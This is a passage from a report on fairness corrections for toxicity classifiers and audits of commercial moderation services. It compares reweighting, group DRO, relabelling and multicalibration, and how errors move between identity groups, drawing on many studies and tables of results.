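| Jewish people | 0.850 | 0.928 | 0.883 | – | – | – |
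| Black people | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.839 | – | – | – |

Both corrections improved BPSN for all eight groups and worsened BNSP for all four groups where Surana measured it. For comments mentioning white people, reweighting reduced the share of misordered BPSN pairs from 22% to 12% but increased the share of misordered BNSP pairs from 5% to 17%. Both corrections lowered BNSP by more than they raised BPSN in all four groups.

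Reweighting left the AUC within each group unchanged, so the model got no better at separating toxic from benign comments about the same group. Among comments mentioning white people, the AUC was 0.763 under ordinary training, which means that in about one in four pairs of a toxic and a benign comment, the benign one scored higher. Reweighting lowered these comments' scores relative to other comments, which prevents some false flags and causes some misses. The AUC for all comments fell from 0.940 to 0.926, probably because the model made less use of identity mentions, which help to predict the labels.

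The table shows dashes for Muslims, gay or lesbian people, Jewish people and Black people because fewer than 50 toxic test comments mention each group, too few for a stable estimate. If their BNSP scores also fell, the corrected model misses more attacks on the people the correction was meant to help.

### What changed at the threshold

The next table shows Surana's results for reweighting at a threshold of 0.5. The error gap, in percentage points, is a group's error rate minus the rate for comments that mention no identity. The calibration gap is the same difference, but in the average distance between scores and observed rates.

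| Comments mentioning | Test comments | Error gap before | Error gap after | Calibration gap before | Calibration gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 276 | 19.9 | 21.7 | 0.077 | 0.232 |
| Black people | 146 | 16.7 | 22.8 | 0.085 | 0.230 |
| Gay or lesbian people | 129 | 16.5 | 12.6 | 0.087 | 0.153 |
| Muslims | 247 | 9.3 | 6.9 | 0.061 | 0.092 |
| Men | 506 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 0.033 | 0.085 |
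| Christians | 474 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 0.032 | 0.049 |
| Women | 566 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.029 | 0.069 |
| Jewish people | 83 | 11.6 | – | 0.134 | 0.160 |

Reweighting improved BPSN for comments mentioning white people and Black people, but the error gaps for both groups grew. An audit using only BPSN would have shown progress for every group.

The samples are too small to establish most of the changes in the error gaps. By the calculation at the start of this report, the increase for white people amounts to about five comments, and the decrease for Muslims to about six. Even the nine extra errors for Black people could be chance, depending on how many decisions changed in each direction, which Surana doesn't report. If 15 comments went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 13.

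The group sizes also add up to 20,644, including the 18,217 comments that mention no identity. The test set has only 20,000 comments, so some may count towards several groups.

Surana gives confidence intervals for the AUCs, and the intervals for all the changes in BPSN and BNSP exclude zero. However, these intervals only account for variation from the choice of test comments. Surana doesn't report repeated training runs, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary if the same models were retrained.

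The calibration gap grew for every group, but the increase is clear only for comments mentioning white people. The confidence intervals before and after training overlap for every other group.

Calibration got worse partly because the reweighted model made some very confident mistakes. The average score of benign comments mentioning white people fell from 0.21 to 0.13, but the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%, or from about 1 comment to 19. The share scoring above 0.99 rose from zero to 3.8%. One of these comments was "His skin is white like the Clintons." The same thing happened on a smaller scale for comments mentioning Muslims and gay or lesbian people. A site that automatically deletes comments scoring above 0.9 would delete more harmless comments about these groups after the correction than before.

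Surana doesn't establish why this happened. The model may have memorised rare comments with large weights and then given extreme scores to similar new comments.

### How group DRO closed the calibration gap

Group DRO left none of the eight calibration gaps distinguishable from zero, but it did so by levelling down. On comments mentioning no identity, the average distance between scores and observed rates rose from 0.010 to 0.118. Adding each group's gap to this figure shows that calibration also got worse for every group except comments mentioning Jewish people.

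This may not be a fair test of group DRO. Surana used a small η, and comments mentioning no identity ended up with 83% of the weight, although they were not the worst-off group.

Group DRO also stopped a common safeguard from working, that of having human moderators decide the comments the classifier is least sure about. With ordinary training, setting aside the least certain 30% of comments reduced the error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 0.75%. With group DRO, the error rate on the remaining comments rose as Surana set more aside, because the model's confidence no longer indicated whether it was right.

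Even with ordinary training, setting comments aside for a moderator worked much less well for some groups. On comments mentioning white people, all three models had an error rate of at least 14%, no matter how many comments Surana set aside. The models often made these errors with high confidence, so those comments never reached a moderator.

### Corrections that cost little

One alternative to reweighting is to hide misleading words during training. Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, found that hiding identity words alone didn't help. They attribute this to a pre-trained language model's ability to predict a missing word from the words around it. Their method, D-BIAS, therefore also hides words that appear alongside identity words much more often than expected by chance.

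They tested the correction on the same Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues had used. On template sentences, the average false positive rate across identity groups fell from 7.3% to 1.8%, and accuracy rose. The model had flagged nearly every benign sentence containing "gay" or "homosexual" before the correction, and it flagged fewer than 40% of them afterwards.

On real comments, the average FPR fell from 3.6% to 1.7%, but average accuracy across the groups also fell slightly, from 90.7% to 89.8%. With fewer false flags but more errors overall, the model must have missed more toxic comments, though Panda and colleagues don't report miss rates. One possible reason is that the words they list as most closely associated with "gay" include slurs and insults, and a model that doesn't see these words in training may not learn that they are toxic. The template test didn't show this increase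 in missed toxic comments. Dixon and colleagues measured errors by group only on templates, so their rebalancing result calls for caution too.

Other researchers have edited the numerical representations of words. The usual method finds the direction that separates words such as "he" and "she" and removes or shrinks it in words that should be neutral. In *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this changes how often a classifier misses hate aimed at women, Black people or Asian people. Full removal tended to increase misses and partial removal tended to reduce them, but only 2 of the 18 effects were statistically significant, both of them increases in missed hate against women. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 18, so this is weak evidence that the errors moved.

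Shrestha and Srinivasan argue that a correction shouldn't make any community worse off. Their method doesn't use group membership. They run the classifier on texts it hasn't trained on and collect every benign text it flags. In each of these, a program replaces the word that contributes most to the flag with a random word, and repeats this until a second classifier stops flagging the text. They add the altered texts to the training data and retrain.

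On their largest dataset, the average FPR for the African American and Hispanic dialects fell from 16.4% to between 14% and 15%, depending on the second classifier. For the white and Asian dialects, it fell from 2.1% to 1.7%. F1 barely changed. Across all datasets and models, 48 of 60 attempts passed their test, which required the gap to shrink by at least 4%, FPRs not to rise, and F1 to fall by no more than 5%. One of the 23 attempts with existing methods passed, but they tried those methods only on the smallest type of model.

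The gains are small, however. The method removed less than two points of the 14.3-point gap on the largest dataset. Preferential sampling removed far more of the gap on the other dataset, but did so by making everyone worse off. The test also uses averages over two sets of dialects, so an attempt could pass even if one dialect got worse. Shrestha and Srinivasan don't report FNRs for each dialect. They focus on false positives because they consider a wrongly flagged post more harmful to its author than a missed one is to the site.

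The ensemble built by Sturman and colleagues had a much larger effect. It reduced the variation in hate scores by about two-thirds, as described earlier, and the variation in violence scores by 62%, while accuracy on the original test set fell by only 0.1%.

Their results also suggest why the correction worked. The ensemble combines 34 scores from three existing classifiers. Before the correction, two of these scores, for "identity attack" and "sensitive topic", accounted for about 70% of its hate predictions, and both were too high for harmless prompts about Black people. The corrected ensemble relied less on these two scores and more on others that were less biased. Sturman and colleagues warn that if all the useful inputs had been biased in the same way, the correction could have reduced accuracy much more.

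### Correcting the labels

If the labels are wrong, changing how a model learns from them may achieve little. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on about 86,000 tweets. It wrongly flagged 16.8% of benign tweets in African American English. They then trained a full-text classifier together with a model given only the dialect, so that the classifier would learn mainly what the dialect couldn't explain. This reduced the rate only to 16.1%. The best of several methods that train on a selected third of the data reduced it to 13.7%.

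Next they tried changing the labels. They had GPT-3, a large language model, take the African American English tweets labelled toxic and rewrite them in white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the rewritten tweet benign, they changed the original tweet's label to benign. They did this for 954 of 8,260 tweets, and agreed with 84% of the 50 changes they checked by hand. A model trained on the new labels had an FPR of 12.7%, lower than with any of the other methods.

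Zhou and colleagues also ran the models on tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey. The original model flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of tweets by white authors. After relabelling, it flagged 10.6% and 6.9%. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so some of the decrease could come from toxic tweets that the model now missed. They present the relabelling only as a demonstration and advise against using GPT-3 translations in real systems. They recommend that speakers of the dialect do the labelling.

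Another experiment used the two-model method to make a classifier rely less on swear words. The false positive rate on tweets containing swear words fell from 64.7% to 43.7%, but on tweets with neutral mentions of minority groups it rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. Overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. The rise may have occurred because the classifier relied more on identity words once swear words counted for less.

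### When errors move and when they shrink

A classifier's ranking of a group's texts determines which combinations of FPR and FNR are possible for that group. Changing the group's threshold, or raising or lowering all its scores together, only trades one kind of error for the other. Both rates can fall only if the classifier gets better at telling violating and benign texts apart within the group.

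Much of the difference between the results comes from whether the method gave the classifier better information or made better use of what it had. Rebalancing added examples of harmless uses that the classifier had never seen. The ensemble could fall back on scores that were already less biased. Relabelling removed mistakes that the classifier would otherwise have learned. By contrast, reweighting in Surana's experiment changed how each group ranked against the others but not the ranking within each group, so the errors moved.

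A correction is more likely to move errors if a group has few training examples, if the correction removes a feature that helps predict the labels, or if the developer judges success by the gap alone.

Most of the evidence that errors can shrink is about false positives. Dixon and colleagues measured misses by group, but only on templates. Panda and colleagues and Shrestha and Srinivasan didn't report misses by group. Sturman and colleagues report higher scores for some hateful requests, but those are selected examples. Some of these corrections may therefore also let through more attacks on the groups they were meant to help.

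The classifiers in these experiments are also small by current standards. Shrestha and Srinivasan's method passed all its tests on the two smallest types of model but only about 60% on the largest, which had 340 million parameters. Many newer safety classifiers build on language models with billions of parameters, and none of these experiments retrained a model that large.

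## Groups and traits that a correction did not target

Developers usually correct a classifier for one trait at a time, such as race or gender, and then check the errors for that trait. The correction can also change the errors for other traits, or for groups defined by two traits together. Researchers call this side effect spillover, and it can be helpful or harmful.

### Fair by race and by gender, but not by both

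A classifier can pass every check on single traits and still treat a combination of traits badly. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that selects all Black men, all white women and nobody else. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, it selects half of each race and half of each gender, but no Black women.

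A correction can produce the same pattern in content moderation. Suppose a classifier screens 4,000 benign texts, 1,000 mentioning each of four groups, and wrongly flags 400 of the 4,000 both before and after the correction.

| Benign texts mentioning | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 16% | 18% |
| Black men | 12% | 2% |
| White women | 8% | 2% |
| White men | 4% | 18% |
| All Black people | 14% | 10% |
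| All white people | 6% | 10% |
| All women | 12% | 10% |
| All men | 8% | 10% |

The gaps by race and by gender have both disappeared, but the classifier now makes more mistakes on texts mentioning Black women, where it already made the most.

A developer could check all four combinations of two yes-or-no traits, but ten such traits give 1,024 combinations. An imperfect classifier also can't be fair to every conceivable group, because the benign texts it flagged are themselves a group with an FPR of 100%. Kearns and colleagues therefore ask for fairness only to groups that a simple rule about people's traits can describe. They proved that finding the worst-treated of these groups is, in the worst case, as hard as a learning problem for which nobody expects a fast general solution, but ordinary learning algorithms can often find it in practice.

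Their training method uses two programs. An auditor searches for the group with the greatest unfairness, and a learner retrains the classifier with a penalty for the groups found so far. The two repeat this many times.

A follow-up study, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), compared this method on four datasets with one that equalises FPRs for single traits only. On three of them, the single-trait method left much more unfairness to subgroups. But it usually reduced that unfairness somewhat, so the table above shows an unusually bad case.

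The researchers used one dataset to predict which American communities have high rates of violent crime. In a version with only two protected traits, the shares of white and Black residents, they could track errors on 400 subgroups during training. At first, the classifier wrongly predicted high crime more often in communities with many white residents and few Black ones. By round 7 it did so more often in mostly Black communities, and by round 13 the bias had flipped back. The differences took about 1,300 rounds to nearly disappear.

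With all 18 protected traits, the method cut the highest unfairness score from 0.026 to less than 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. These results are from the training data, so results on new data could be worse. The score multiplies a group's FPR gap by the share of the data made up of benign cases from that group. A score of 0.026 could mean a gap of 26 points for a group whose benign cases make up 10% of the data.

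This measure can overlook small groups. In Surana's test set, only 0.6% of comments mentioned gay or lesbian people, so the group's score could never exceed 0.0065, even if the classifier flagged every benign comment about them.

### The debiasing paradox

A correction can also hurt the worst-off people if the trait it targets is correlated with one it ignores. Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2020) call this the debiasing paradox in *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of already underrepresented groups*.

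In their model, judges select the best candidates from a pool. Each candidate is either green or orange, and either a star or a circle. True quality has the same distribution in all four groups, but the judges overrate green candidates by 0.5 standard deviations and underrate stars by 1.5. Colour and shape are correlated, with 80% of stars green and 80% of circles orange. The table shows what these settings imply if the judges select 20% of all candidates. Without bias, they would select 20% of each group.

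| Group | Share of candidates | Judges' bias | Selection rate | Selection rate with a colour quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green circles | 10% | +0.5 | 50% | 59% |
| Orange circles | 40% | 0 | 31% | 25% |
| Green stars | 40% | −1.0 | 7% | 10% |
| Orange stars | 10% | −1.5 | 2.2% | 1.4% |

The judges favour green over orange and circles over stars. Because most green candidates are stars, the judges select 15% of green candidates and 25% of orange ones, which looks like discrimination against green. A quota that selects 20% of each colour helps the green stars, but it also helps the green circles, who were already far ahead, and hurts the orange stars, who were furthest behind.

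If f is the share of stars that are orange, this happens when

$$\text{penalty for stars} > \frac{\text{bonus for green}}{1-2f}.$$

Here f is 0.2 and the bonus is 0.5, so any penalty above 0.83 is enough. As f approaches 0.5, the correlation disappears and the required penalty grows without limit.

Something similar could happen in moderation if a developer sets a separate threshold for each dialect, but the classifier's main problem is with a topic that speakers of one dialect discuss more often. Speakers of the other dialect who write about that topic could then be worse off.

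Smirnov and colleagues also simulated quotas on real data. Among City of Chicago employees, men who work part-time already rarely hold the best-paid positions, and a quota for women in those positions would reduce their share further. In a database of scientists ranked by citations, a gender quota would likewise reduce the share of men outside the United States. The two traits don't have to be correlated for this to happen, because a quota that lowers the number of men lowers it for all men, including those at a disadvantage for another reason.

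### How often correcting one trait worsens another

*Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* (Chen, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 correction methods on five datasets about income, reoffending, credit default and healthcare use. Each dataset had two protected traits, such as sex and race. The researchers corrected for one trait and measured how the gap for the other changed. The combinations of five datasets, two traits, four types of model and three measures of fairness gave 120 scenarios for each method, each run 20 times.

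The gap for the untargeted trait grew in 57.5% of scenarios on average across the methods, and in 88.3% for the worst method. These figures count every increase, however small, and a correction with no real effect on that trait would still widen the gap about half the time by chance. The share of scenarios with a large and statistically significant increase is more informative, at 29.1% on average and 69.2% at most.

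The harm was concentrated in a few methods. Three of the 11 accounted for almost two-thirds of the large increases, while reweighting caused a large increase in only 2.5% of scenarios.

Reject option classification, one of the three harmful methods, changes a model's least confident decisions to favour the disadvantaged group over the advantaged one. Suppose it is used to reduce sex bias. The model's confidence tends to be low for white women and non-white men, because each group has one advantaged and one disadvantaged trait. The method then gives more white women a favourable decision and more non-white men an unfavourable one, which helps women relative to men but widens the gap between white and non-white people.

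Chen and colleagues also found that harm was less common when people with an advantage on one trait tended to have an advantage on the other. In the credit data, where the correlation between the traits was slightly negative (−0.07), correcting for one trait worsened fairness on the other in about 80% of scenarios. In the reoffending data, where the correlation was slightly positive (0.07), it did so in 37%. However, the study had only five datasets, all with correlations close to zero, so other differences between the datasets may explain the pattern.

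Correcting for both traits at once lowered accuracy by an average of 2.4%, compared with 2.1% for a single trait, but the loss in F1 was about twice as large (1.7%, compared with 0.8%). Reweighting for both traits narrowed the largest gap between combinations of the two in 90% of scenarios. A developer who knows which traits matter can therefore often avoid this kind of spillover, at least with tabular data, since none of these experiments used text.

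### Spillover in language models

Two studies tested whether reducing one stereotype in a language model strengthens others. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation*, used ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They tried to reduce bias about gender, race, religion or profession, one at a time, using four methods:

- **Logit steering** finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates phrases such as "He is" and "She is", and removes it from one layer.
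- **Activation patching** does the same in the last five layers.
- **BiasEdit** changes some of the model's weights so that a stereotype and its opposite become equally likely.
- **Prompt debiasing** adds an instruction to avoid the bias.

They measured the results with StereoSet, a collection of sentences with three possible continuations. If a neighbour is Hispanic, for example, the continuations are that he doesn't speak English, that he went to college and is a teacher, and that dogs have funny tails. The stereotype score S is the percentage of cases in which the model finds the stereotype likelier than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The coherence score L is the percentage in which it finds at least one of the two sensible continuations likelier than the unrelated one. The overall score is

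$$L \times \frac{\min(S,\,100-S)}{50}.$$

The 160 experiments gave 480 measurements on traits that the correction didn't target. The overall score got significantly worse in 31.5% of those measurements. It got significantly better on the targeted trait in only 20.6% of experiments.

Some of this harm may have nothing to do with bias, because the overall score also falls when a model becomes less coherent. If coherence falls from 90 to 85 while the stereotype score stays at 60, the overall score falls from 72 to 68. Also, only BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score on the targeted trait in more than half of its runs. Many of these results therefore show a crude intervention damaging the model rather than a successful correction moving bias elsewhere.

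Religion had both the largest helpful and the largest harmful spillovers. Chand and colleagues suggest that models represent religion, gender and race in overlapping ways, so that changing one disturbs the others. They also point to a simpler explanation, that StereoSet has few examples about religion. It has only 78, so a single changed answer moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points.

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used a method closer to how developers train chatbots. They trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another without a separate reward model. All the training questions were about gender and came from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. The researchers then tested the models on nine other traits.

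Half of the BBQ questions are ambiguous. For example, one describes a male and a female preschool teacher and asks which is good at the job, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The other half give enough information to identify the right person. The table shows how results on untargeted traits changed in both studies.

| Study | Measurements | Significantly worse | No significant change | Significantly better |
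|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chand and colleagues | 480 | 31.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Paraschou and colleagues, ambiguous questions | 27 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| Paraschou and colleagues, clear questions | 27 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

A few of the published significance values must be wrong. For example, Qwen went from 360 to 419 correct answers out of 432 on ambiguous questions about transgender people, but the paper lists this increase as not significant. The counts in the table could therefore be off by one or two, but helpful spillover was clearly more common than harmful spillover.

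Physical appearance was the exception, with accuracy on ambiguous questions falling by 11 points in Mistral, 14 in Llama and 2 in Qwen. Accuracy on clear questions rose in all three models, including from 68% to 88% in Llama. This is probably because the models became more likely to name a person, which is right when the question gives enough information and wrong when it doesn't. The effect resembles lowering a classifier's threshold. Accuracy averaged over both kinds of question improved for every trait in every model, so reporting only the average would have hidden the drop on ambiguous questions.

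Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more stereotyping, because a guess that contradicts the stereotype also counts as wrong. The training and test questions had a similar format, and Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate what the models learned about bias from what the models learned about the format.

*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) reports that correcting small language models only for gender and race bias also reduced their bias about nationality, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance.

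There is also evidence that some traits can be corrected separately. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, removed selected internal features from the model Gemma-2-9B. This weakened its race and gender stereotypes about jobs without making it worse at recognising the race or gender associated with a name. But when they chose features in the same way to correct the model's assumptions about which jobs require which education, the bias increased.

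### Multicalibration

Developers who correct for one trait at a time may have to keep repairing the damage from earlier corrections. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, propose a way to correct for many groups together. They call a classifier multicalibrated if its scores are approximately calibrated for every group in a chosen collection, where the groups can overlap.

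Suppose four groups are equally common, and 20% of texts mentioning Black women or white men are violating, compared with 80% of those mentioning Black men or white women. A classifier that gives every text a score of 0.5 is calibrated for each race and each gender, but not for any combination of the two. If the collection of groups includes the combinations, the classifier must score them differently, for example with scores of 0.2 and 0.8.

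The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a collection of groups. Each group needs a rule that decides, from the available data, whether a text belongs to it.
2. Start with an existing classifier's scores, or with 0.5 for every text.
3. Divide each group's texts into score bands, such as 0.6 to 0.7.
4. Use labelled texts to compare the average score in each band with the share of texts that are violating.
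5. If the two differ by more than a tolerance α, shift the scores of all texts in that group and band by the difference.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until no group has a sizeable band that is off by more than α.

Correcting the scores for one group can make them wrong for another. Lowering the scores of texts that mention Black women also lowers the average for all texts that mention women, which may have been right before. But the algorithm must eventually stop, because each correction reduces the mean squared distance between the scores and the true probabilities, which can't fall below zero. Shifting the scores of a share w of all texts by the measured difference Δ reduces this distance by wΔ². For example, a shift of 0.2 for 5% of texts reduces it by 0.002.

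Because every shift improves the scores overall, multicalibration should not reduce accuracy much. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that the mean squared distance need never exceed that of the best classifier in a given set by more than 6α. This guarantee is weak when violations are rare. With α at 0.01, it allows an increase of 0.06, but if 8% of texts are violating, as in Surana's data, even giving every text a score of 0.08 would keep the distance below 0.074.

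The number of labelled texts the algorithm needs grows at most in proportion to

$$\frac{\log(\text{number of groups})}{\alpha^{5.5}\,\gamma^{1.5}},$$

where γ is the smallest group's share of all texts. Adding groups is cheap, since going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles the requirement. Halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 2.8. This is an upper bound, and real data may require less.

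Small groups are still a problem. Estimating the share of violating texts in a single band to within 5 points can take almost 400 labelled texts. Five of the eight identity groups each had fewer than that in Surana's entire test set. Repeated corrections on so few texts would mostly fit noise. *MCGrad* (2025) lists this risk among the reasons companies have seldom used multicalibration, along with the difficulty of handling large datasets with many groups. The paper presents a faster version with safeguards, already used in a large production system.

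Multicalibration also doesn't make error rates equal. The FPR for texts mentioning Muslims is measured only on the benign ones, and no rule can pick those out before someone labels them, so they can't be a group in the collection. If base rates differ, the conflict between calibration and equal error rates remains. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues think unequal error rates are sometimes right. Tay-Sachs disease is more common among Ashkenazi Jews, and they argue that a genetic test should predict the risk accurately in each population, even if that means more false positives among Ashkenazi Jews.

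Developers can include every combination of up to four features, for example, without listing each group separately. The features can be anything a program can detect, such as a comment's length or whether it contains a swear word. But the guarantee doesn't cover groups defined by a dialect the program can't recognise, or by an author's religion if the site doesn't know it. The guarantee also relies on the labels, so a multicalibrated classifier can reproduce the annotators' biases and still pass every calibration check.

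## What audits of moderation systems have found

In the experiments described so far, researchers trained or altered the models. Many websites instead use a classifier from a company such as Google or OpenAI, and outsiders can't see how it works or what its developer has done to correct it. Outsiders can only send it texts and compare its answers with labels, which is called a black-box audit. Such audits have found many false flags and many misses, often for the same groups, but they have rarely shown whether a correction caused either.

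### Opposite errors from one service

*Lost in Moderation* tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. It used four datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain consist mainly of explicit language, while SBIC and ToxiGen focus on implied hate, which avoids slurs and often doesn't name its target. One ToxiGen text, for example, links people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin. SBIC contains real posts, whereas a language model wrote much of ToxiGen. Each table cell gives the false positive rate and then the false negative rate, in percent.

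| Service | ToxiGen (implied) | SBIC (implied) | Civil Comments (explicit, long) | HateXplain (explicit, short) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2 / 51.9 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1 / 35.5 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 16.4 / 63.9 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6 / – | 9.0 / 53.4 | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 |
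| Perspective | 1.2 / 75.4 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 |

(The table omits OpenAI's FNR on ToxiGen because the published figure doesn't fit the published accuracy.)

Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, would seem far too lenient if tested only on ToxiGen and too strict if tested only on HateXplain. Given 1,000 hateful and 1,000 benign texts like those in ToxiGen, it would catch 246 of the hateful texts and wrongly flag 12 of the benign ones. With texts like those in HateXplain, it would catch 794 and wrongly flag 423.

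A lower threshold would help Perspective catch more implied hate. Its AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so it usually scored hateful texts above benign ones, but most of the hateful texts still fell below the threshold. On HateXplain its AUC was only 0.70, so it ranked posts poorly. A site that lowered the threshold would therefore also wrongly flag more blunt but harmless posts.

Jigsaw's documentation for Perspective reports AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. The auditors got a similar AUC, 0.97, on Civil Comments, but Jigsaw also published that dataset, and Perspective did much worse on the other three datasets.

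### Groups with too many flags and too little protection

The services most often wrongly flagged texts about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. Google's service was the most extreme, flagging 385 of ToxiGen's 400 texts about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were benign, so it wrongly flagged at least 185 of those 200. The services missed attacks on disabled, Asian and Latinx people especially often. They also missed many implied attacks on LGBTQIA+ people, who were therefore affected by both kinds of error.

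The researchers also swapped words in about 35,000 sentences, replacing each of 34 words for marginalised groups with a counterpart, such as "straight" for "gay" or "Christian" for "Muslim". Terms for gay people raised the score by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ category. Words for Latinx people usually lowered the score relative to words for white people. A lower score makes harmless posts about Latinx people less likely to be flagged, but it also makes attacks on them easier to miss, which fits the high miss rates.

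The researchers examined 928 false flags and 1,086 misses by hand to find the causes of the services' mistakes. Neutral mentions of a group made up 15% to 27% of the causes they assigned to false flags at four of the services, but only 6% at Perspective. Among the misses, 19% to 28% of the causes were implied hate, and another 8% to 15% were unfamiliar words for the target. Because the services rely heavily on group names, they flag harmless texts that contain those names and miss attacks that don't. Weakening a classifier's association between the names and hate would reduce false flags, but it wouldn't help it recognise attacks that don't name their target.

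Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the labels. The researchers judged 2% to 13% of the false flags to be hateful after all, depending on the service, and 7% to 12% of the misses to be harmless.

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked only at false flags, because they wanted to know whose stories AI writing tools would block. They tested five services on about 544,000 short texts, such as tweets and comments, and 24,000 texts related to generative AI, including summaries of films and television shows. For each of nine identity groups, they divided the group's FPR by the FPR for the whole dataset. (For services that return only scores, they compared median scores instead.)

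Almost every group, including men and white people, had more false flags than average on at least one service. Anthropic's model Claude, used with a moderation prompt, wrongly flagged about 25% of acceptable texts about men in the generative AI set, compared with 8% of all acceptable texts. Content about non-Christian religions was the most consistent problem, with significantly higher rates or scores on all five services.

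The services also tended to flag texts about disability as self-harm, texts about gay or straight people as sexual, and texts about non-Christian religions as hate. A developer who corrected only the hate category would leave in place many of the false flags on texts about disability.

Perspective did best in this audit. Its worst ratio was 1.58, for LGBT content, while most other services reached 2 or 3 for at least one group. Proebsting and colleagues connect this with Jigsaw's long work on the problem, which includes the rebalancing experiment by Dixon and colleagues. But they didn't measure misses, and *Lost in Moderation* found that Perspective missed more than half of the hateful texts in both implied-hate datasets. The two audits can't show whether Jigsaw's corrections contributed to those misses.

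### One sentence, seven systems

Moderation systems can treat the same sentence very differently. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose language models. The study used 1.3 million sentences, generated by combining 125 groups with a fixed set of phrases. Most were attacks such as "All [group] are [insult]", sometimes followed by a call for harm, and the rest were neutral or positive. Every group received the same phrases, so any difference in how a system treated two groups came from their names.

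For attacks on "woke people", the average score ranged from 0.42 with OpenAI's service to 0.94 with Mistral's. For attacks on Christians, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.97. The standard deviation across the seven systems was above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups. The systems agreed most on severe slurs.

These scores aren't on a common scale, so a lower score doesn't always mean fewer flags. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that OpenAI's service flags texts above about 0.40 and Mistral's above about 0.63. An average of 0.42 is close to OpenAI's threshold, so OpenAI's service probably missed many of the attacks on "woke people", while Mistral's probably flagged most of them.

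Each of these two services uses the same threshold for every group, which may look fair, but Fasching and Lelkes point out that the bias may have moved "upstream" into the scores. "Upstream" refers to where in the system the bias arises. They had no earlier version to compare, so their audit isn't evidence that a correction moved any errors.

The systems also disagreed about positive sentences. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to praise of white nationalists, and OpenAI's gave 0.02. Claude scored sentences such as "All [slur] are great people", with slurs for Black people, between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. Whether such a sentence is hateful depends on who wrote it, so a site using Claude would delete some affectionate uses of a slur, and a site using OpenAI's service would let through some contempt disguised as praise.

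The sentences are artificial, and real abuse is more varied. The comparison still shows that switching services can change which groups the errors affect, even if the site's rules stay the same.

### The retirement of Perspective

Many sites now have to replace Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the tool's last day. Jigsaw says there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and it isn't offering direct help with moving to a replacement. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the *New York Times*.

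Researchers also depended on Perspective. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data in 29 of these papers, and to evaluate the models' output in 61. When Perspective wrongly flags a harmless text about gay people, researchers may remove that text from a model's training data and later give the model a worse score for writing something similar.

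The results from *Lost in Moderation* give a rough estimate of how errors would change if a site replaced Perspective with another moderation service. On 1,000 benign and 1,000 hateful comments like those in Civil Comments, Amazon's service would flag 42 more benign comments than Perspective and miss 128 fewer hateful ones. OpenAI's would flag 138 more benign comments than Perspective and miss 47 more hateful ones.

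Which system performs better for a particular group can depend on the type of text. For LGBTQIA+ people, the auditors calculated each system's AUC on a mix of texts about the group and texts from the whole dataset. On Civil Comments, Perspective scored 0.86 and OpenAI 0.72, but on ToxiGen, Perspective scored 0.73 and OpenAI 0.86. These figures are for the 2024 versions, and OpenAI has since introduced a newer moderation model.

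### Reclaimed slurs and written policies

Some of the likely replacements are guard models, language models trained to judge whether a text is harmful. Some guard models read the policy as part of their instructions, so a site could try to correct an error by rewriting the policy, without retraining the model. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this on reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves as a sign of pride or affection.

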